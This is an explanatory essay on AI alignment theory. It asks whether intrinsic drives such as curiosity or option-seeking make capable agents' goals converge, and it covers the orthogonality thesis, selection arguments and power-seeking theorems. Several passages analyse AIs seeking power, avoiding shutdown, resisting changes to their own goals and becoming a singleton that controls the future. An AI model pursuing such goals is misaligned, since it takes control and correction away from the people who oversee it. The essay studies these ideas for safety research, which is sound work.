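# Do built-in drives make an agent's goals and its capability correlate?

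## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. The name comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a philosophy paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it leaves open whether some are more common than others. Training, evolution and commercial competition all favour agents that get results. If agents that value novelty, control or open options for their own sake get better results, capable agents will tend to have those goals, even though this isn't logically necessary. But that tendency may never appear if ordinary tasks already make exploring and keeping options open useful as a means to an end.

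Two simulated mice learn by trial and error in a maze of many rooms. In training, the first mouse earns a point for every room it has not seen before. The second earns points only for eating, but the food appears in a different room each time, so it has to search. By the end of training, both search the maze thoroughly and might look the same to an observer. The experimenter then puts a permanent bowl of food beside the entrance. If the first mouse has come to value novelty itself, it keeps exploring new rooms. If the second values only food, it eats and stays put. In that case, the mice have different goals even though they are equally good at searching the maze. The question is whether, as agents become more capable, more of them come to value novelty for its own sake.

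### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's defence of it

Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He does not require the ends to be sensible. An artificial mind could have the sole fundamental goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of computing digits of pi forever, and still be superb at working out how. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Some philosophers would call this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan flawlessly, and planning determines what an agent can do to the world.

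Bostrom attaches several caveats. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of motives. An agent may also count as having a goal only if the goal is connected to its decision-making, and that connection takes processing power. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he warns that a pairing of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice.

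Stuart Armstrong opens *General Purpose Intelligence*, the longest defence of the thesis, by conceding that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"), and some are so unwieldy that the agent would need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. He sets these aside and also declines to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely in any dynamical sense. He defends only the claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal *can exist*.

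Armstrong's argument starts with an ideal agent and moves to ones that could be built. AIXI, a mathematical model of an optimal agent that no computer could run, maximises whatever reward signal it is given, so in pure theory its goal can be chosen freely. In a thought experiment, a similar agent with some goal G tries to design the best G-pursuing machine that could fit in the real universe. If it succeeds, such a machine can exist, whoever ends up building it. A critic must therefore hold that for some goal G, no designer, training regime, evolutionary pressure or human society with a million years to work could produce an efficient agent that pursues G. For superhuman AI, Armstrong adds that if engineers can build an oracle, a system that only answers questions accurately, they could attach it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle about the results of each option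 and pick the best one for G, and the pair would be a superintelligence with goal G.

The oracle step assumes that someone can build a powerful predictor without interfering goals of its own, which is close to what a sceptic would dispute. The defence is still a strong argument that the agents the thesis describes can exist, but it doesn't estimate how common they would be, as Armstrong acknowledges. He writes that in practice a specific team will build the first AIs using specific methods, which will probably target a narrow part of the space of goals. For designers, the thesis amounts to a warning that intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals.

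### Possible pairings and likely pairings

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that over the whole space of designs, "there exists at least one possible agent" with the goal in question. This existence claim can be true however strongly goals and capability correlate. Suppose a laboratory trains 200 agents, and 100 do well on a battery of tasks while 100 do badly. Eighty of the capable agents value novelty for its own sake, as do twenty of the weak ones. All four combinations are therefore possible, but learning that an agent is capable still raises the chance that it values novelty from 50% to 80%.

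Logical orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of capability and goals could exist. Statistical independence is the claim that, in a stated population of agents, knowing an agent's capability tells you nothing about its goals. Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that readers go from the first claim to the second. The word "orthogonal" makes this easy to do, since many people who know some statistics take it to mean "uncorrelated". The EA Forum's short reference entry *Orthogonality thesis* contains both readings in consecutive sentences, first that intelligence and motivation "are not mutually interdependent", and then that an agent "could in principle" combine any level of intelligence with any motivation.

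Cooper ran two informal polls to find out how common the confusion is. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and Cooper reports that a comment under the second poll may have steered people, so the polls show little except that the phrasing matters a good deal. A commenter on the essay illustrated the logical point with an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: one could in principle give a car any goal, but this has next to no bearing on the goals that real cars will have.

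Cooper also separates correlation, where an agent's intelligence predicts its goals, from convergence, where agents' goals become more predictable as their intelligence increases. If weak agents have a hundred different goals and nearly all strong agents share one, goals converge. But if weak agents divide evenly between valuing food and valuing novelty, and strong agents divide evenly between valuing control and valuing money, capability predicts goals very well, even though a strong agent's goals are no easier to guess than a weak one's. Armstrong argues mostly against an extreme form of convergence, in which every superintelligence that humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. The hypothesis about built-in drives requires only that capable agents tend somewhat towards valuing a few generally useful things.

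### What a correlation claim has to specify

Anyone who claims such a tilt needs to specify which agents it applies to. In the comments on Cooper's essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described one coherent population as all 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte programs, restricted to those that pass some test of intelligence. He accepts something like statistical independence between goals and capability in such a population, but thinks the population is a poor guide to the systems people will build, because programmers do not pick programs at random. Other populations include animals, reinforcement-learning agents from one laboratory, and commercial language models, and a correlation in one need not hold in another.

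Capability must be measured separately from goals, so here it means how well an agent achieves results on a stated range of tasks, whatever it values. If the only test is how fast a mouse covers an unfamiliar maze, mice that love novelty will score well almost by construction, and the resulting correlation is not evidence about capability in general. Goals are harder still to measure. As Cooper notes, they have no natural order, so a researcher has to choose a measure, such as how much food a mouse will give up to see a new room. Armstrong's informal criterion is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. This identifies goals from behaviour but does not separate what the agent values for its own sake from what it pursues as a means to something else.

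The correlation can also depend on the process that produced the population of agents. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a blog essay, distinguishes orthogonality in design, where engineers can build a system to optimise any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a finished system can switch between arbitrary goals. A planning program with a separate world model, planner and reward comes close to runtime orthogonality, because one can swap the reward without changing the rest. A neural network that learned to act by trial and error usually can't be separated this way, because the same adjustments shaped both its skills and its aims. Separately, if the laboratories with the most computing power also happen to favour curiosity bonuses, capability and curiosity will correlate in their agents even if curiosity contributes nothing to capability.

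A recent objection to the thesis also concerns process. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, because they learn human values from the same text that gives them human knowledge. If he is right, one kind of training ties values to competence, but other kinds could still produce other pairings. Heylighen also makes the bolder claim that any intelligence whose values were separate from its knowledge would face the frame problem, an explosion in the number of possibilities to evaluate, so no physical machine could compute a realistic utility function. That would count against the thesis itself. But chess programs handle a similar explosion by approximating, so the argument seems to show that an agent needs good shortcuts, not that it needs particular final goals. Heylighen also holds that organisms have an evolved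 urge to maintain themselves, whereas language models have no such urge and take their goals from users' prompts. On his account, then, the answer to the question about built-in drives would be opposite for organisms and language models.

### Task reward, intrinsic reward and empowerment

Most of the controlled evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected total reward. The standard total is the sum over all steps of γ^t · r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

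A task reward, also called an extrinsic reward, is given for success at whatever the designer cares about, measured for example by points in a game or distance to a target. An intrinsic reward is given for something such as novelty or control, whether or not the agent has made progress on the task. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) illustrates the difference with two students, one who does his mathematics homework because he finds it interesting and one who does it to get a good grade. Designers turn to intrinsic rewards mainly when task rewards are sparse. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scores only when it finds an object or reaches an exit. An agent that moves at random almost never gets that far, so it has almost no reward to learn from.

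A curiosity bonus is the most common remedy. The experimenter trains the agent on task reward plus β times the bonus, where the weight β sets how much curiosity counts. One simple bonus gives the agent 1/√n points on its n-th visit to a room, so it gets 1 point on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "artificial curiosity", an early version of the idea, rewards the agent for surprises it can learn from. The agent gets no reward for pure noise, which always stays surprising but teaches it nothing.

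Empowerment rewards control instead of novelty. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later observes:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(S; A), where I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

A is the action, S is the later observation, and H measures uncertainty in bits. H(S) is the uncertainty about what the agent will observe, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is the information that the action carries about the observation. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all probability distributions p(a) on the available actions, so it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does.

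Suppose a mouse is in a room with four levers, each of which lights a lamp of a different colour. If it picks levers with equal probability, there are four equally likely colours, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the lever removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 bits. If the levers do nothing and the lamp always shines white, there is only one possible outcome, and empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. If every lever lights a lamp at random, four colours still appear, but the lever no longer predicts the colour, and empowerment is again 0. Empowerment also depends on the mouse's senses. If the levers work but the mouse can tell only warm colours from cold ones, two of each, it has 1 bit. Without noise, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. On an open grid with moves in four directions, that gives 2 bits for one step. For two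 steps there are sixteen sequences of moves but only nine places to end up, so empowerment is log₂ 9, about 3.2 bits.

That makes empowerment a fair mathematical stand-in for option-seeking, which is acting to keep or increase the number of outcomes one can still bring about. It is crude because it counts outcomes and ignores how good they are, so the room with four lamps scores higher than a room with one lunch. It can also conflict with curiosity. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent with an incomplete model of its world may mistake unexplored territory for noisy territory and avoid it to protect its empowerment, whereas a curious agent would explore it. "Built-in drives" therefore covers goals that can conflict, and a result about novelty-seeking does not automatically apply to control-seeking.

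### Bonus, goal and means

A sentence such as "this agent is curious" may describe the agent's training, its values or its tactics. The curiosity bonus is a term that the experimenter wrote into the training formula. The agent's values after training may be different, and researchers have to infer them as its learned objective, the goal that best explains its behaviour. A bonus of 1/√n has almost vanished by the end of a long training run in a single maze, and the trained mouse may simply run to the food. Conversely, a mouse that never received a bonus might come to value new rooms for themselves if, in every trial, a new room came before a meal. Armstrong describes something similar in people, who tend to adopt assigned aims as their own when they work under a standing threat or for a steady wage.

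An agent can also seek options purely as a means. Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formulates the claim about power as the claim that instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals tend by default to seek it. The theorems on power-seeking concern tendencies of this kind. Bostrom dislikes calling these tendencies "AI drives", since filing a tax return serves nearly everyone's ends but nobody has a drive to do it. "Drive" fits better as a name for a tendency, inborn or learned, to value a useful thing for its own sake.

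An agent that explores only as a means to its goals need not explore any worse than one that values exploration for its own sake. Arbital takes the case of an AI that cares only about paperclips. A critic who says that it would miss electromagnetism for lack of pure curiosity has identified a policy that yields more paperclips, and an efficient agent would see that as well as the critic does. This reply assumes that the agent is efficient. Every real agent is bounded, with limited planning, memory and data, and may fail to work out what exploration would bring. The argument that selection favours option-seeking goals starts from these limits.

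Of these possibilities, only a final goal in the trained agent bears directly on whether goals and capability correlate. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising instrumental reasons. So even if final goals were entirely independent of capability, capable agents would explore more and keep more options open wherever that served their goals. Both sides of the dispute therefore predict a correlation between capability and option-seeking behaviour. To tell the two views apart, an experimenter has to remove the benefit of that behaviour, as with the bowl beside the entrance. Salge and colleagues describe the biological counterpart, in which evolution can favour a mechanism such as curiosity because it helps on average, and the mechanism then keeps producing the same behaviour after circumstances have changed and it does harm. Even with the benefit removed, a mouse that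 keeps wandering for a day may only be repeating a habit. If it gives up food, week after week, to reach rooms it has never seen, it probably values novelty.

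## The argument that selection favours option-seeking goals

In April 2026, a writer using the name lumpenspace posted *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* on LessWrong. Lumpenspace grants logical orthogonality, including the possibility of a brilliant agent that wants only paperclips, and accepts that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But lumpenspace expects the agents that survive a long period of training, self-modification and competition to have goals that "natively route through intelligence, option-preservation, and world-model expansion", because such goals give an agent a Darwinian advantage over rivals with narrower ones.

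This claim about populations counts only against the statistical independence of goals and capability, so it is compatible with more of the orthodox position than the essay's title suggests. In the strong form of the orthogonality thesis given on Arbital, creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. An engineer who fully understood intelligence might find a paperclip-maker as easy to build as anything else, even though paperclip-makers might die out once they had to compete.

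The argument comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who developed it on his blog in response to an idea of Steve Omohundro's. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) had argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to do certain things, such as improve themselves, unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. The usual list also includes self-preservation, efficiency and the acquisition of resources. Bostrom treats these as means to whatever the agent ultimately wants, but Land holds that they are the only real purposes. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental ..." he writes. Pollack quotes this passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys* and partly accepts it. A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. On this view, food and status helped people's ancestors to survive, and people came to want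 them for their own sake.

Pollack finds this plausible as a history of natural values, but calls Land's further step, ruling out any purpose beyond nature, a statement of faith. The selection argument doesn't need that step. It needs a useful means to harden into an end in some agents, and those agents to do better than the rest. Lumpenspace does not number the steps, but they come to four premises:

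1. Agents differ in their goals, the more successful ones survive or leave more copies, and the copies mostly keep the goals of the originals.
2. In a rich and changing environment, success depends heavily on intelligence, knowledge of the world and open options.
3. An agent that values these things for their own sake secures them better, or more cheaply, than an agent that wants them only as means to a narrow goal.
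4. The competition lasts long enough for that advantage to spread.

If all four hold, option-seeking goals will become more common among successful agents.

### How a means becomes an end

Biology offers good evidence that selection can build drives. Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal that knows nothing about poison spits out a bitter berry because it dislikes the taste. Ancestors with that dislike were less likely to eat something fatal. The dislike makes the animal reject a bad choice before that choice can kill it. Curiosity could have evolved in the same way, in animals that could not work out what they would gain by exploring.

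Lumpenspace adds evidence from human history. An alien watching a rocket launch or the Large Hadron Collider would not guess that evolution had shaped the builders to gather calories and find mates. An inherited drive to explore the next valley has led people to map the cosmic microwave background. Critics answer that a rocket is only a peacock's tail, the result of an old drive for status misfiring in a high-tech setting. Lumpenspace accepts this description but says it supports the argument, because intelligence changed what the old drive led people to pursue.

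The human case shows that aims can broaden, but not that broader aims help those who hold them to survive and reproduce. Some of lumpenspace's own examples suggest the opposite. People use birth control, found monasteries and ruin their lives over chess. A celibate monk's love of contemplation may well have grown out of a drive that helped his ancestors, but he will have no children to inherit it.

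### What a narrow goal costs

Most of the disagreement is about whether wanting options for their own sake gives an agent any advantage over wanting them as a means. Lumpenspace argues that a narrow goal carries a "compute penalty", extra thinking that an agent with a more general goal could avoid. On this view, a highly capable paperclip-maker has to learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to beat its rivals. It has to preserve its concept of a paperclip through every major change in its picture of the world, including changes to its basic categories (ontology shifts). It has to keep treating paperclips as its ultimate goal even after working out that the goal was an accident of training. It must also reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and hold off competitors who pursue capability directly.

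Lumpenspace compares this to running a translation layer between physical reality and a loose human notion of bent wire. People translate well enough to order paperclips online, but lumpenspace thinks an agent with the extra layer may lose to one without it in a ruthless contest for control of the long-term future.

Several of these burdens fall on every competitor. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake also has to learn physics and hold off rivals, and its goal needs translating too, since "intelligence" and "options" are at least as vague as "paperclip". In the empowerment formula, the number of options depends on which outcomes the agent can tell apart, so an agent that acquires a new sense or a new theory has to decide whether the finer distinctions count as new options. Its desire for options may also be an accident of training. The relevant penalty is the difference between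 the two agents' burdens, which lumpenspace does not estimate.

An older post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, attributes the disadvantage to the resources an agent uses for production rather than for thought. It argues that an AI that stops making useless paperclips can devote everything to its own continued existence, and that over time it displaces the others. The post compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. Suppose two agents can each double their resources every year, but one of them turns a tenth of its resources into paperclips at the end of each year. After ten years, the paperclip-maker has 357 times what it started with, and its rival has 1,024 times. But a patient paperclip-maker would make no paperclips until it had no rivals left, and until then it would grow as fast as an agent whose goal was growth.

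The fullest defence of the patient paperclip-maker is the Arbital entry *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, last updated in 2017 by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and other editors. It describes the agent's plan as a chain of subgoals. To make paperclips, the agent needs control of matter. It must explore to find matter, build interstellar probes to explore, and gather materials in one place to build the probes. Further down the chain, it lays the next twenty sets of rails for a cart of titanium, and at the bottom it moves a controller upward. At every level, the agent has to avoid spoiling the steps above.

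An agent that wants only to hoard resources needs almost the same chain of means and ends as one that wants paperclips. It judges its plans by whether they lead to more resources rather than more paperclips, but most of the thinking goes into probes and rails, which are the same for both. An agent that could not fit means to ends in this way could not build a factory or even walk across a room. Yudkowsky concludes that one more link at the top of the chain should take very little extra thinking.

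A drive can also waste effort. Yudkowsky contrasts an agent that acquires resources to make paperclips with one that acquires them whether or not they are useful for making paperclips. The second keeps collecting long after it should have stopped. He notes that the best chess programs look for the move that gives the best chance of winning, which sometimes means giving up the queen. They are not made of competing urges to protect the queen or control the centre regardless of later consequences. The novelty-loving mouse wastes effort in the same way when it leaves the bowl by the entrance to search empty rooms.

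Yudkowsky's reply assumes an efficient agent, but real agents are bounded. Lumpenspace's better answer is that selection also tests how an agent copes with "unknown unknowns". A mouse that has never found food behind a closed door has no reason, given its goals and what it knows, to open one, but a curious mouse opens it anyway.

A mouse without curiosity can still learn that opening doors tends to lead to food, and it will then open them to get food. So a drive such as curiosity should help most where experience is scarce and planning is weak, and its advantage should shrink as agents get better at learning and planning. In that case, selection would favour drives among weak and middling agents but not among the strongest, which is the reverse of what lumpenspace predicts.

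### A model of selection

How quickly selection spreads a drive depends on how much the drive improves an agent's chance of success. In an example with illustrative numbers, an experimenter trains 1,000 agents, of which 100 have a drive to keep their options open. All 100 succeed at the task. The other 900 each succeed with probability 0.4, so about 360 of them do. About 22% of the 460 successful agents therefore have the drive. The experimenter discards the failures, copies the successes until there are 1,000 agents again, and repeats. After the second round 41% of the agents have the drive, and after the third 63%.

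The general rule is the Price equation, which bears the name of the geneticist George Price. Let z be 1 for an agent with the drive and 0 for an agent without it, so that the average of z is the share of agents with the drive, p. Let w be the number of copies an agent leaves, and w̄ the average of w. If copies keep the goals of their originals, the new share is the average of w·z divided by w̄. Subtracting the old share gives

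change in p = average(w·z)/w̄ − p = Cov(w, z)/w̄

The last step follows because the covariance Cov(w, z) is, by definition, average(w·z) − w̄·p. Now let agents with the drive leave w_D copies on average and the others w_N. Then average(w·z) = p·w_D and w̄ = p·w_D + (1 − p)·w_N, so

Cov(w, z) = p(1 − p)(w_D − w_N)

Only relative numbers of copies matter, so we can use success rates for w. In the first round, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.054. Dividing by the average success rate, 0.46, gives a rise of about 0.117 in the share of agents with the drive, from 10% to nearly 22%. Dividing the same covariance by the product of the standard deviations, 0.3 for the drive and about 0.498 for success, gives a correlation of about 0.36 between having the drive and succeeding.

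The direction of change depends only on the gap w_D − w_N. Suppose the other 900 agents learn to keep their options open as a means, so that both groups now succeed 90% of the time. The gap, the covariance and the correlation are then all zero. Apart from chance, the share stays at 10% however many rounds the experimenter runs, even though every agent now keeps its options open. Suppose instead that agents with the drive waste so much effort that they succeed with probability 0.2, against 0.4 for the others. The covariance is then 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.018, average success is 0.38, and the share falls to about 5% in a single round.

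A small difference in efficiency can matter a lot if selection repeats many times. Yudkowsky supposes that an agent might need 5% more computation to check its plans against a complicated final goal. He answers that a competent agent would do the extra computation. That is good advice for anyone who cares about the goal, since a more efficient assistant that hoards resources and never gives them back is useless to them. Under selection, though, the more efficient design spreads whether or not it is useful to them.

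If agents without the drive used 5% more computation and therefore succeeded 5% less often (a rate of 0.95 rather than 1.0), agents with the drive would become the majority after 43 rounds. Within the first round, the correlation between having the drive and succeeding would be only about 0.07, and a study of a few dozen agents would probably miss it. The extra computation could also reduce successes by far less than 5%, or not at all. Lumpenspace and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about how much the extra computation reduces success and still expect different outcomes, because lumpenspace is considering Darwinian competition over a long period and Yudkowsky is considering what one competent agent would choose.

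Selection can also eliminate the correlation it produces. With success rates of 1.0 and 0.4, the correlation rises from 0.36 at the start to about 0.70 when 63% of agents have the drive. Once every agent has it, goals have converged, in Cooper's terms, and the correlation disappears because there is no variation left. An observer of the final population would also need to study an earlier or separate one to see that selection had occurred.

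### Cheap copies and early winners

In the model, the agents that succeed at the task are also the ones that multiply, but in practice less successful agents can multiply faster. A commenter on lumpenspace's essay points out that ants are very successful because they suit their particular environments. Small programs that need almost no resources to copy themselves, and that copy useful tricks from one another, might outcompete very smart agents by being fast, numerous and varied. Suppose agents without the drive still succeed only 40% of the time, but each success leaves three copies in the time an agent with the drive leaves one. They then leave 1.2 copies on average, against 1.0 for agents with the drive, whose share falls from 10% to 8.5% in one round. The drive becomes rarer even though its correlation with success at the task is 0.36.

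Lumpenspace replies that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This reply seems right about contests for control, but it narrows the claim from agents that persist to agents that dominate. Lumpenspace also contrasts a claw, which helps in one niche, with intelligence, which helps in all of them. But intelligence also uses resources, and an agent that never leaves its niche may do better with the claw.

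Selection could also end early if one agent or authority became a singleton, meaning that it had no rivals left. A paperclip-maker that grew fast enough to become one would have to win only once, and then nobody could punish it for its narrow goal. Lumpenspace calls this the real crux, and answers that the winner would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself, manage a solar system and police its own descendants, all of which take a great deal of intelligence.

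This shows that a singleton needs intelligence as a means, but not that it would come to value intelligence for its own sake, or that a rival which did would replace it, since there are no rivals. In the Price equation, the covariance between a trait and fitness is zero in a population of one. Selection could start again among the singleton's copies or parts if it failed to stop their goals from drifting. Lumpenspace thinks this likely, because real neural networks are messy physical systems that do not store their goals anywhere protected from change. Whether an early winner ends selection depends largely on how accurately an advanced AI could preserve a goal while copying and improving itself, which is an open engineering question.

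### Goals that change within an agent

The version of the Price equation above assumes that copies keep the goals of their originals. The full version has a second term for changes between an agent and its copies:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + average(w·Δz)/w̄

Here Δz is the difference between an agent's own z and the average z of its copies. Land's idea that means become ends belongs in this term. Suppose that agents with and without the drive succeed equally often, but in every round 2% of the copies of agents without the drive come to value options for their own sake. The share of agents with the drive rises from 10% to 11.8% after one round and to about 15% after three. The drive spreads even though it gives no advantage and doesn't correlate with capability. A correlation would appear only if the change happened more often in capable agents than in weak ones.

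Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis gives a reason to expect capability and goals to correlate. Lumpenspace cites it against the view that an agent's beliefs improve with intelligence while its values remain unaffected by them. Taylor argues that agents express their values in terms of their concepts, which change as the agents become more intelligent. For example, someone who wants above all to remain the same person may learn enough physics and philosophy to doubt that "the same person" has one clear meaning. They then have to decide what they care about, and their old values may not determine the answer.

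"Oblique" goals lie between orthogonal goals and "diagonal" ones, which would all converge on one point as intelligence grew. Taylor rejects both extremes, and thinks complete convergence is unlikely because even an ideal reasoner has some freedom in its preferences and starting assumptions. Lumpenspace goes further and says that goals move towards valuing more intelligence. Taylor's argument about concepts doesn't show this, since a change of concepts might turn a love of paperclips into a love of exploration, or a love of exploration into a love of one branch of mathematics. The obliqueness thesis therefore makes some correlation between capability and goals more likely, but lumpenspace still needs selection to explain why the favoured goals would be option-seeking.

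A standard argument holds that a capable agent would resist such changes to its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates it with a paperclip-maker that considers switching to thumbtacks. The agent still values paperclips when it makes the decision, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping the old goal is likely to lead to more.

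Land answers with a variation on a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the usual version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee the killings and opposes them. Land imagines a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not anticipate without taking it. For Land, the desire to take the pill is the "will to think". The example shows that an agent cannot always check a change of values in advance. But Gandhi could reasonably refuse for that reason, or look for a safer way to become more intelligent. The thought experiment gives no evidence about which choice would leave him better off.

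Miller and colleagues describe a situation in which changing a goal serves the old goal. An AI wants Alice to play Nice in a game and promises her a reward if she does. Once she has played Nice, the AI would gain nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this and plays Mean. If the AI could visibly rewrite its goals so that breaking its word would count as a heavy loss, she would believe the promise and play Nice. They argue that, in most cases, such a rewrite makes sense only if the AI expects it to serve its old goal, cares how other agents will treat it, and has goals that those agents can at least partly observe.

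How much of its original goal an AI keeps depends on the number and power of the other agents. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change its goal, so Miller and colleagues accept the orthogonality thesis in full for that case. An AI that faces a few powerful agents will probably modify its goals somewhat. When many equally powerful agents are all barely surviving, each can gain a slight advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal in return for better treatment, until nearly all of them want almost the same thing. In the last two cases, the changes depend on the AI's intelligence, so capability would predict goals.

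Where agents can read one another's goals, competition could select against the drives that lumpenspace expects it to favour. A binding promise and a fixed refusal to give in to blackmail, two of the changes that Miller and colleagues consider, are useful because they remove the agent's option to do otherwise. An agent that valued open options for their own sake might be reluctant to make such commitments, and others would then have less reason to trust it.

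### Results that would count against the argument

Lumpenspace names five findings that would count against the argument:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, with no drift towards wider options.
- In complex environments, agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets.
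- Reflection does not tend to unsettle parochial goals in people or AIs.
- A singleton locks in a narrow goal before selection can act.

A mostly sympathetic commenter had trouble making the claim concrete enough to bet on. Four of the five findings concern whether goals stay fixed, but goals could drift a good deal without option-seeking ones becoming any more common among capable agents. Only the comparison between agents that optimise for intelligence and agents with rigid targets directly addresses the gap in success rates, and it tests the drive against a weak alternative. A rigid agent may lose because it is rigid, whatever it values. The agent Yudkowsky describes has a narrow goal but flexible means, and it explores, learns and stockpiles whenever doing so will lead to more paperclips.

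A fairer test would be to train agents with and without the drive on the same tasks for the same length of time, let both groups learn to explore, and compare their success rates. Researchers have measured such gaps in simulations, and competition between AI companies provides a much less controlled comparison. Repeating the test with better planners and more training would also be useful. The gap should shrink as the agents improve if the drive helps only because agents are bounded, but it should persist or grow if lumpenspace is right that narrow goals limit capability.

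## What theorems show about tasks that reward keeping options open

A drive to keep options open gives an agent no advantage if competent agents without the drive keep them open anyway. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments keeping options open is the best policy for most reward functions. The agents in their theorems only maximize reward, yet most of them avoid shutdown and go to places from which they can still reach many others.

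The theorems concern Markov decision processes, which have a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and a probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted total reward. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and work out how the optimal policy changes as the reward function varies.

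### Two doors and four rooms

Suppose a mouse stands in front of two one-way doors. The left door opens onto a passage that leads to one room, and the right door opens onto a hall that leads to three. The passage and the hall give no reward. Once the mouse enters a room, it stays there forever and collects that room's reward at every step. The experimenter draws the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, and the mouse knows them all. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right door is the better choice three times in four.

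Each of these mice wants its best room and doesn't care about having three to choose from. A mouse whose best room is the middle one on the right would not give up a crumb to stop the experimenter from bricking up the other two, whereas a mouse that valued open options for their own sake would.

In the example, capability also correlates with option-seeking behaviour, even though the mice's goals are unrelated to their capability. The experimenter assigned the rewards without regard to how capable each mouse was. Suppose a mouse works out the best door with probability c and otherwise picks a door at random. It goes right with probability 0.75c + 0.5(1 − c), or 0.5 + 0.25c. The weakest mice (c = 0) therefore go right half the time, and the strongest (c = 1) go right three-quarters of the time.

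### The formal definition of power

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total the agent can expect from state s under reward function R, then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

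E is the expectation over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So POWER is roughly the average reward per step that the agent can get from then on.

Suppose each reward in the maze is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From the hall, the mouse can collect the best of three rewards at every later step, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) times that reward. POWER multiplies this value by (1 − γ)/γ, so the two factors cancel and the hall's POWER is the expected highest of three draws, 3/4. The passage has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. With n rooms, the hall's POWER is n/(n + 1), so each extra room adds less than the one before.

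POWER can rank situations differently from empowerment, which is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, empowerment keeps changing as that number switches between odd and even. They also describe two environments with equal empowerment, even though the agent can choose an early stop and a late stop independently in only one of them.

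An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second move is optimal for two-thirds of uniformly drawn reward functions, because the less powerful state gives access to two of the three places where the agent might want to settle. When the best place is one of those two, going through the more powerful state is a detour.

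### The symmetry argument

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution assigns all its probability to a function that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a result that would hold for any distribution, and got it by swapping rewards between states.

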